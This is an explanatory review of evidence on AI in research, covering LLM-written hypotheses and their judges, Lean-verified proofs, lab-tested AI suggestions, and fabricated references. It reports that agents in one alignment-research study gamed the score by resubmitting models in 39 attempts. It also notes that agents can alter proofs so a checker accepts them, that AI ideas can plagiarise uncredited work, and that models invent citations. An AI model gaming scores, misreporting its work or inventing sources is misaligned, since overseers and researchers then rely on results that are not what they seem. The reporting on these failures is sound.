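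The test would be worthless if the models had already seen the authors' answers, so Bao and colleagues left out arXiv, because common training datasets contain the full text of its papers. They also searched a public training dataset for passages from their own sources and found four matching paragraphs, all false alarms. The puzzle could also give the answer away, since a question like "Does A increase B?" is already most of a hypothesis. To catch such cases, they had an LLM paraphrase 1,000 human hypotheses 20 times each and measured how similar the paraphrases were to the originals. They then discarded any puzzle or background containing a sentence whose similarity to the authors' hypothesis reached the level that 95% of the paraphrases had reached.

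Some puzzles still hinted at the direction of the authors' hypothesis. Two people read 300 of the remaining puzzles with their backgrounds. One judged that 92% gave no hint, and the other 82%. Most of the puzzles that gave hints were phrased as goals, such as how to enhance something.

The survey shows what kinds of hypotheses the models propose and which ones scientists like. It can't show whether the models' hypotheses are better or worse than scientists' own, because the authors rated only AI hypotheses and knew an AI had written them. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and several, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are from 2024.

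### Few hypotheses of no effect

In this study, a null hypothesis predicts that an effect is absent, for example that wind makes no difference to when butterflies migrate. Researchers usually set up the null hypothesis in a statistical test hoping to reject it, but here they expect it to be true. Such a hypothesis is worth proposing when others expect an effect, because if it is right, it can save them years of work on something that isn't there.

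Only 0.8% of the human papers contained such a hypothesis, and all 26 models proposed them even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where a human paper did contain one, none of the models proposed one. Giving the models the paper's whole introduction or live web search didn't close the gap.

Bao and colleagues suspect that LLMs propose few null hypotheses because of their training data. Scientists tend to publish positive results more than null ones, so the data contains far more claims that something has an effect than claims that it doesn't. Another possible cause is the later stage of training, in which models learn to give answers that people like. That explanation looks weaker, since models without this stage didn't consistently propose more null hypotheses.

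The gap is small in absolute terms, since only about one in 125 human papers has a null hypothesis. The comparison also favours the humans, because authors may have had early results when they formed their hypotheses, and some probably settled on the wording after they knew the outcome. Bao and colleagues doubt that asking models for more negative answers would fix the problem, but they base this on an experiment that encouraged LLMs to give more extreme scores. Asking for null hypotheses is a different task, so it may still be worth trying.

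The published literature may have changed in the same way. Bao and colleagues ran a classifier over the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 to find statements of no effect, no difference or no relationship. On average, 74% of medical abstracts and 77% of social science abstracts contained none. This share had been falling before LLMs, plausibly because of reforms such as registering a study's plan in advance, but it rose sharply in both fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The rise was sharper in medicine, where the range of topics also narrowed.

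The timing fits an effect of AI, but the missing null hypotheses can explain very little of the rise. About a quarter of abstracts contain a null statement, and if 0.8% of papers propose a null hypothesis, most of those statements must report results. Even if AI removed every null hypothesis, the share of abstracts without a null statement would rise by less than one percentage point. Bao and colleagues suggest another route that could matter more, which is that LLMs may steer researchers towards questions with very large datasets, where even tiny effects reach statistical significance. They also had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 to test whether LLM editing deletes null statements, and found no change.

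The analysis doesn't identify which papers used an LLM, so it can't separate AI's influence from other changes in those years, such as the end of the pandemic, which had shifted what medical researchers worked on.

### Variety

A scientist who asks several chatbots for a hypothesis would like a range of ideas. Models that answer without first working through a long chain of reasoning gave the least varied hypotheses for the same paper of any group, although the models came from eight companies. Reasoning models gave more varied hypotheses, and their variety was not significantly different from that of the human authors.

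Bao and colleagues measured variety by converting each hypothesis into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculating how spread out the points were. This captures whether hypotheses are about different things, but it can't distinguish an insight from a wild guess, because both are far from the other points. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with older findings that chatbots all suggest the same ideas, since most leading models now reason before they answer.

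### Which ideas scientists would take up

When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher on average. An extra point of feasibility added 0.13, and one of novelty added 0.12. Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists are averse to risk, especially in biology and medicine, where probability counted for slightly more. A less critical reading is that a hypothesis an expert thinks is probably false may be a poor use of a year, however original it is.

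Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as less novel but more feasible and more probable. If scientists mostly take up the suggestions closest to their existing work, an assistant that offers a wide range of ideas may still have little effect on what they study.

Senior scientists were less willing than their junior colleagues to pursue the AI hypotheses, even though they rated them as highly. The researchers call this a residual reluctance, but it was very small. Between the least and the most cited scientists in a field, willingness differed by about 0.16 points on the nine-point scale, after accounting for their ratings of the idea itself. Almost all of the reluctance was in the social sciences, where combining the estimates for each field gives a difference of about 0.5 points, compared with 0.12 in medicine and 0.06 in biology.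 Established scientists may have less need of ideas from anybody, since they have projects and staff to keep going.

These answers record what people said they would do. Nobody has yet followed the participants to see which hypotheses they tested.

### Can an LLM pick out the good ideas?

An LLM can write hypotheses far faster than a scientist can read them, so many systems that generate ideas use another LLM to choose among them. Bao and colleagues could check how well this works against 25,139 expert ratings.

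Three models rated the ideas using the same instructions and scale as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure, and a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the scientists' scores. The models scored nearly every idea somewhat above the middle of the scale, while the scientists scored weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the models to use the extremes of the scale barely widened the range of their scores.

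The judges also favoured machine-written ideas. DeepSeek R1 scored the LLMs' hypotheses at 7.30 for novelty and the authors' own at 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists never rated their own hypotheses, so the judges could in principle be right, but a judge that shares training data with the model that wrote the hypotheses is unreliable. An automated research system that scores its own ideas this way will probably rate some of them as good even if none are.

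Asking an LLM to choose between two hypotheses worked somewhat better than asking it to score each one separately. When choosing, the models picked the hypothesis the scientist preferred in 53% to 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. But their choices shifted when the researchers rephrased the question without changing its meaning.

Bao and colleagues also trained a model to judge hypotheses, starting from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. They trained it on pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist, and it gives each hypothesis a score *s*. The predicted chance that a scientist prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B)), which is 73% if A scores one point higher. The version trained on biology agreed with biologists whose ratings weren't used in training on 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best ready-made scoring models were close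 to chance on the same pairs.

Those figures look less modest when compared with how often human experts agree. The researchers calculated from the reviews of 26,731 conference submissions that two independent reviewers prefer the same paper in 61% of cases, and they conclude that their model beats human agreement. The comparison is loose, since the reviewers were judging whole papers by other people, and most had not written on the same puzzle. It still limits how much agreement anyone should expect, because a judge that matched one reviewer perfectly would disagree with the next about four times in ten.

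*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave LLM agents the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. It then compared these with the papers that people in those areas published in 2026, rather than asking for opinions. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the directions people pursued than at choosing the concrete approaches people used. This suggests that an assistant is more useful for listing topics than for designing the study. But a community can be wrong about what is worth doing, and the benchmark gives no credit for a good idea that nobody else had.

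### New wording for old ideas

Reviewers who call an AI idea novel may just not know the paper it came from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts read 50 LLM-generated research documents. They were told to assume each one might be copied and to look for its source, rather than rate its novelty as usual.

The researchers found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) paraphrased existing methods or borrowed heavily from them without credit, and the original authors confirmed these cases. The total rises to 36% if plagiarism claims that the researchers couldn't verify are included. Plagiarism detection software did not solve the problem because it mostly looks for matching text, and a method that keeps the same steps under new names shares few words with the original.

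Gupta and Pruthi's result helps explain why reviewers in 2024 found LLM ideas so novel. A reviewer who spends an hour or less on a proposal, and has no reason to be suspicious, will miss a disguised copy of a paper they haven't read. The instruction to search for similarities also creates the opposite bias, because people who look for them tend to find some. Checking with the original authors guards against this only partly, as they may be quick to see their own work in somebody else's.

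The developers of the AI Scientist, whose papers were among those accused of uncredited borrowing, replied that many of the overlaps were missing citations of a kind common among human authors. The comparison with humans is a fair point, because Gupta and Pruthi's figures cover only machine-written documents and don't show how many human proposals would fail the same search. But a person who leaves out a citation usually knows the field well enough to add it when asked, while an LLM's user may not know that a citation is needed. The AI Scientist's own novelty check, which relied on keyword searches, often misclassified established techniques as new.

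Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a commentary by scientists there and at the US National Institutes of Health, which holds researchers responsible for ensuring proper attribution. To do this, researchers have to search the literature for each suggested idea, under several descriptions, before building on it, which uses up some of the time the assistant saved. The documents in Gupta and Pruthi's study are from early 2025 or before. Newer assistants can search for related work themselves, which should help if users ask them to.

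### Agents that beat 28 researchers

The best evidence for AI's ideas comes from a study with a clear numerical goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open LLMs, such as lying under pressure and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could see each other's results.

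A method's score was the geometric mean, over three to five tests, of the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each. A geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero, so a method had to improve on every test to score above zero. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, where an ordinary average would give 27%. Methods that damaged the model's general ability also failed.

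For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for the same tests. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents' best methods also improved the models on a test the agents had never seen, for all ten behaviours. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4, compared with $150 for a researcher's.

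The contest was uneven in ways that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it because some attempts score well by luck. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing a result and couldn't revise them. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's abilities. The scoring rule is so strict that one failed test is enough to disqualify an idea, but an agent that saw the failure could fix the idea half an hour later. A fairer trial would let the researchers revise their ideas too, though 150 attempts each would take them a very long time.

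Agents did about equally well whether they started from a researcher's idea (30 runs) or chose their own (another 30). Both groups had read the same human-written literature beforehand, so this shows only that one more human idea added little.

The winning ideas were mostly not very original. In the work on models' tendency to agree with users, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on a single approach that built on published work. When the researchers required agents to submit only ideas that an LLM judged novel, their methods did as well or better on the scored tests but had mixed results in a wider set of conversations. The LLM also rated these methods as more novel than the human ideas, but this is weak evidence of novelty because LLM judges favoured machine-written ideas in Bao and colleagues' data.

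### Judging ideas when nothing can be measured

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a much less flattering test from the same month. Two of the three researchers who built it work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model is given both proposals in a pair and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

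The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly between two proposals 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would manage 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models at the time, were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. The researchers found some signs that models judging two answers to the same question give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

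With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is too wide to rank the models reliably. Almost all of them scored close enough to 50% that guessing could explain the result, and models that did well on general tests of agents did not always do well here.

The human standard is also shaky. Before the discussions, the researchers' agreement was only 53%, barely above chance. It rose to 68% after they had talked and the team had kept only the confident judgements, and to 77% once the close calls were also removed. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models could form a considered opinion, because the researchers seemed to have had about ten minutes per proposal and the models could neither search the web nor think for long. Even a model that agrees with experts can be wrong, since the expert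 reviewers' opinions of untested ideas in Si and colleagues' study predicted the outcomes poorly.

The same company's models beat researchers at finding methods in one study and could barely tell good proposals from bad ones in the other. This is most likely because the agents in the first study didn't need good judgement. As an invented example, suppose that only 3% of an agent's ideas are good. If it tries 150, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one good idea, which it can identify from the scores. A researcher whose ideas are good 20% of the time, but who can try only four, has a 59% chance. Agents have this advantage wherever tests are quick, cheap and reliable. Mathematics comes close when a computer can check a proof.

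In most fields, testing an idea takes a long time. Each project in Si and colleagues' study took about 100 hours of work, and a team that studies migrating butterflies gets one season a year. Someone therefore has to choose which idea to test before there is evidence for it, and neither LLMs nor hurried experts have done this well.

A numerical goal also has to measure the right thing. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. They excluded those attempts, none of which had produced a winning method. They expect a future in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods at a scale that people can't match, and people refine the best ones. Agents can't search this way when nobody has yet worked out how to measure a problem.

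## Which AI-suggested findings have held up, and how were they checked?

Checking a mathematical proof by computer is the easiest reliable test in science, which is largely why so many of the AI results that experts accepted in 2026 are in mathematics. Suggestions in biology and chemistry need experiments, so laboratories test only a few of them. Anyone can confirm in an afternoon that a pattern exists in a DNA database, but working out what it does can take years.

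### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof includes every step, even those that mathematicians normally leave for readers to fill in. Lean is the most popular proof-checking program among mathematicians. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first writes the statement as code: if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, there is a whole number *k* with *a* + *b* = 2*k*. The proof then has to supply *k*, which is *m* + *n*, and derive 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*) from a basic rule or a theorem that Lean has already checked. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, however convincing the proof looks.

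Formal proof checking suits LLMs well because the proof's author doesn't have to be reliable. An agent can submit a thousand bad proofs and lose only computing time. The obstacle used to be human labour. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, and then had the proof formalised. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formalisation took about 20 years of human work. Agents now do most of the work of translating proofs into formal language.

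The largest case so far is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people, eight of them for mathematics.

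The theorem was already accepted, so the agents confirmed a human finding. But the work also turned up many typographical errors and 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, which human experts had relied on for decades. The most serious concerned the published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and the team had to work around that argument.

### The statement still needs a reader

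Lean's kernel checks only that a proof proves the statement in the code. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, shows how that statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, but Lean accepts it as well-formed.

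That slip is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A worse error is to include a condition in the code that no numbers can meet, because the statement is then vacuously true and an agent can prove it in one line.

Usually a mathematician who knows Lean can spot either problem by reading the statement. This is harder when the statement depends on long definitions. Axiom's version of the classification needs about 5,600 lines of them, in a library that AI wrote, including definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense for a classification theorem, because if one of the definitions described the wrong group, a real group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be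 false.

Buzzard also went through OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. He counted 290 that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" could assume that a computer had checked the main result. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Buzzard has no particular reason to expect trouble in the rest, though as of mid-November nobody had tested them systematically.

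Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and he could check the proof only after the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel can also have faults, and Lean's developers reported one in August 2026. A kernel fault is a much smaller worry than a wrong statement, because the kernel is short and many people use it.

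A written proof may also contain mistakes even when its formal version is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about ten thousand agents worked on it for 88 hours, and that translating and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An agent can change the argument to get Lean to accept it, so the theorem could be proved while the written version still contains a mistake. Anyone who uses a step from the written paper should therefore check it.

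Bastounis and colleagues prove that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because the language is ambiguous. Human translators face the same ambiguity. The result covers the worst case over all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often an LLM mistranslates an ordinary paper. Their examples of actual mismatches are more useful for that, although they don't give a rate.

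In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, says he believes results verified in Lean but calls this an appeal to authority, since he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them himself. Trusting a referee's approval is also an appeal to authority, and a less reliable one. But Friedman is right that running the checker doesn't teach a mathematician why the theorem is true.

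### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

Experts have examined one of these claims thoroughly and in public. In October 2026 OpenAI presented a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. The proof doesn't cover the "mass gap", the other half of the Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI gave its material to five outside experts, chaired by physicist David Gross.

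Lean had already verified the proof, but an expert committee still had to decide whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was a bit too weak to establish that the object OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem that an object with certain properties exists can also be true of a simpler object with those properties. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

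The checking took a group of leading specialists several weeks. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They withheld the material while they worked, which annoyed many mathematicians. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written version was 1,147 pages long. On 25 November the committee released everything it still held, marked as unassessed, and said that physicists as a community should set any policy on delays.

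The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work the construction is based on. Proof checkers do not check for this. A Lean file must name every theorem it uses, but it can use an idea from a 1980s paper without citing the paper.

Credit for the Navier–Stokes work was also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on closely related problems, with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says OpenAI's run began after word of their progress had reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts. Gusev and Bernal Neira report both accounts without trying to settle the dispute.

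People also have to judge whether a theorem is worth having. In September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration saying that AI companies harm the field by using mathematical problems as benchmarks. Gusev and Bernal Neira disagree that aiming AI at famous problems causes the harm, and they point out that anyone with access to the models can do it. Even so, when 722 papers arrive at once, specialists can't sort the important from the unimportant in a few weeks.

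### Suggestions tested at the bench

Google's AI co-scientist is the best-known LLM system whose suggestions biologists have tested in the laboratory. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described three tests in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025).

In one case, the co-scientist ranked existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and specialists picked five of the leading candidates to test on cancer cells in a dish. Three inhibited the cells. At least one of those, binimetinib, already had some laboratory evidence for this disease. The team then looked for candidates without such evidence and tested three. One of them, an experimental compound called KIRA6, worked in several cell lines.

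These results are encouraging, but "three out of five" is hard to interpret. Specialists who knew the field chose the five drugs, so the figure measures the system and the specialists together. Many cancer drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, but only a small share of them go on to help patients. To isolate what the co-scientist added, the team would have needed to test a second set of drugs that the same specialists had picked without it.

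The second test was on liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. The co-scientist suggested a short list of three types of protein that control how genes are switched on and off. The peer-reviewed paper *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) tested drugs against all three, so no target on the short list went untested. In small lumps of lab-grown human liver tissue, drugs against two of the three reduced scarring. But one outside researcher told New Scientist, for *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists "superpowers"?* (2025), that the drugs were already well established as antifibrotic.

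In the third test, the co-scientist had to guess a result that a laboratory already had. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They found that the DNA builds its own protein shell and then takes tails from several viruses, which lets it enter different hosts. The group put the question to the co-scientist before publishing the finding. Two days later, the co-scientist had produced five hypotheses, and the top-ranked one matched the finding. The team published its account in *Cell* as *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (2025).

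The match impressed people because the answer was secret, but part of it had already been published. A 2023 paper by the same group had shown that this DNA takes tails from viruses, and Penadés told New Scientist that all the pieces had been published separately and the system had put them together. Combining them is useful, and a good graduate student might need months to do it, but it is different from predicting something the literature gave no hint of.

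Robin, a system of AI agents from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, interprets experimental data and uses it to propose the next round of experiments, which people run. For dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin proposed ripasudil, an eye drug already used for glaucoma. The drug made cultured retinal cells clear more waste, which may slow the disease, but nobody has shown that it helps patients.

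Research on older robot scientists, which didn't use LLMs, set a better standard for counting successes. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), King and colleagues listed all 20 hypotheses that Adam, the yeast-gene robot, had tested and reported that the tests supported 12 with no previous evidence. They then searched the literature themselves and found strong existing evidence for six of the 20. Readers could therefore work out a success rate and see how much of the success was rediscovery.

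A success rate can mislead if the check is weak, even when it counts every attempt. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory set out to make 58 new inorganic materials, using robots to mix and heat ingredients and recipes from language models trained on published ones. Its developers reported success with 41 of the 58 in 17 days, based on automated analysis of each material's X-ray pattern. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Many of the supposedly new compounds appeared to be known ones with their atoms arranged less regularly. Anyone who automates experiments should probably spend more on independent measurement than on making the next sample.

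### An enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system by searching DNA data. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a set of enzymes that sit beside an array of repeated DNA sequences. CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, was also first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. Anthropic said Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). One of them spotted the repeats by eye, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026).

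Other scientists can easily check a pattern like this by looking up the same sequences and seeing whether the repeats are there and the enzymes sit next to them, but finding out what the system does takes experiments. In early October its function was still unknown. It could be a defence, as CRISPR is in bacteria, or something that never becomes useful. Biologists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and showed what they were for only about twenty years later. Anthropic has built its own laboratory for such experiments, so the wait may be shorter this time.

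The dispute is about whether the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told Hunt that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

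If that is accurate, it rules out the two most worrying explanations, that the finding leaked through the model or that staff read it in the logs. It leaves open Mestre's own suggestion about human guidance. The search's prompts and intermediate logs would help with that, because they would show whether somebody had pointed the agents towards this family of viruses or this kind of repeat. The two groups may also have independently found the same thing in the same public data, as human teams fairly often do.

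The overlap makes the pattern more believable, since a second group had noticed it separately or at least seen it first. It also weakens the case that Claude found something people would otherwise have missed. A literature search could not have revealed the overlap, because the Copenhagen work had not been published. The Navier–Stokes dispute is similar. In both cases, researchers used a company's assistant on unpublished work, and the company then announced something close to it. Even if neither company did anything wrong, scientists with a valuable unpublished result now have a reason to be careful about where they type it.

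### Successes without a count of failures

Each of these accounts starts with a success, so they are almost useless for estimating how often AI suggestions are right. Suppose twenty laboratories each try an assistant on their hardest problem, and each has a 10% chance of a striking result. There is an 88% chance that at least one will get one. If laboratories publish only their successes, readers won't know how many others tried and failed.

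Selection also happens within a single project. If an assistant lists 1,000 drugs, experts test the ten most plausible and three work, the success rate is 30% for those ten. The rate for the full list is unknown because the other 990 were not tested. Calculating a success rate for the enzyme search would require knowing how many other patterns the agents flagged and what happened to them.

Retractions are not a reliable measure of how many papers contain errors. Three of OpenAI's 722 papers have been withdrawn, but the error rate is 0.4% only if somebody has read the other 719 closely enough to find their mistakes. All three were among the papers without Lean code, where readers have to find errors themselves, so the true error rate in that group is probably higher.

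The better approach is to check a sample drawn from everything a system wrote. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) did this in *Kosmos* for their agent of the same name, which reads papers and analyses data for up to 12 hours before writing a report. They had independent scientists judge 102 statements from three of its reports.

| Type of statement | Statements checked | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
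| Results of data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines several results | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

The agent was least reliable on interpretation, the part of a report that claims a discovery. That result is based on only 19 statements, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, and the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact numbers. If a conclusion depends on five statements and each is right 79.4% of the time, all five are right only about a third of the time, assuming the errors are unrelated.

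The audit is limited because the developers organised it, it covered only three reports, and a statement can be accurate without being new or interesting. It dates from 2025, and a 2026 agent would probably do better. Still, unlike a list of discoveries, it gives users reason to expect that roughly one statement in five needs correcting, and an idea of which ones to check first.

Outsiders could now run a bigger audit without a company's help, because Gusev and Bernal Neira published their agents' entire unedited output as of 25 September 2026, including weak drafts. If specialists checked about 250 randomly chosen statements from it and found around 80% accurate, they could estimate the accuracy of the whole output to within five percentage points. The two researchers found no major errors in the part they have checked, but this is weak evidence about the rest unless that part happens to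 be typical.

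## Do AI tools report the existing literature accurately?

Researchers have looked for invented references in millions of papers, because it is relatively easy to check whether a cited work exists. Checking whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it requires reading both, so the evidence on that kind of error comes from much smaller samples.

### Asking a model for a reference

An LLM can write a complete reference, with author, title, journal and year, for a paper that doesn't exist, and early chatbots often did. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* describes an April 2023 test in which researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5 for 30 short medical papers, each with at least three references and their numbers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. One reply cited two papers that didn't exist and a real one with the wrong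 year, volume, page numbers and PubMed number. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in experiments from 2023 to 2025, between 19.9% and 91.4% of LLM-generated references were invented.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that included newer models. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 published biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. They counted any existing paper as real, even if it wasn't the one they had removed. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

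| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct, among those | Every detail correct, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 51.7% | 14.9% |

When a model named a real paper, it nearly always got the journal and year right, but it often gave the correct first author and made up the others. One likely reason is that papers usually cite each other as "Smith et al.", so first authors' names appear far more often in the training text than their co-authors' names. Someone who searches for the title will find a real paper and may not notice the wrong names.

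Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it refused to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were invented. Refusing is the right response when a model lacks the information, but only two of the 26 models did it often.

The test was probably harder than ordinary use. Fifty of the 69 passages contained a fabricated reference when they were published, so there may be no real paper that makes some of their claims. The models generally invented new references rather than repeating the published fabrications.

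### What live search changes

Major chatbots can now search the web before they answer. A search gives the model a real record to copy, but the model can still mix up two records or fill in an address from memory.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often AI tools invent web addresses. They tested every link that ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025 gave in answer to a set of research questions. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. This could wrongly count real pages that the archive never saved, although they argue that their other choices make the estimates conservative.

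Between 3.0% and 13.3% of the links were invented, depending on the model. The rate was 4.8% for chatbots with search and 10.7% for deep research agents, which look up more sources and write longer reports. However, the study covered only two such agents. Google's invented 13.3% of its links and supplied almost three quarters of the agents' total, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the chatbots. These results reflect how each company built its product more than they reflect deep research in general.

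Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because websites blocked it. The researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser and found that nearly all the pages existed. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

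This fixes one kind of error cheaply. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

### Counting papers that don't exist

Authors can catch a model's mistakes before they publish. Zhao and colleagues measured how many remain by examining 111 million references in 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, a free archive of published biomedical papers. Their data run to August 2025 and include a random tenth of the recent papers in PubMed Central.

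They extracted each reference's title and searched for it in an index built from two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were websites or had titles that the software had cut in the wrong place. An LLM removed the references that were unlikely to be academic, which lowered the unmatched share to 2.33%, and a second search with cleaner titles lowered it to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar.

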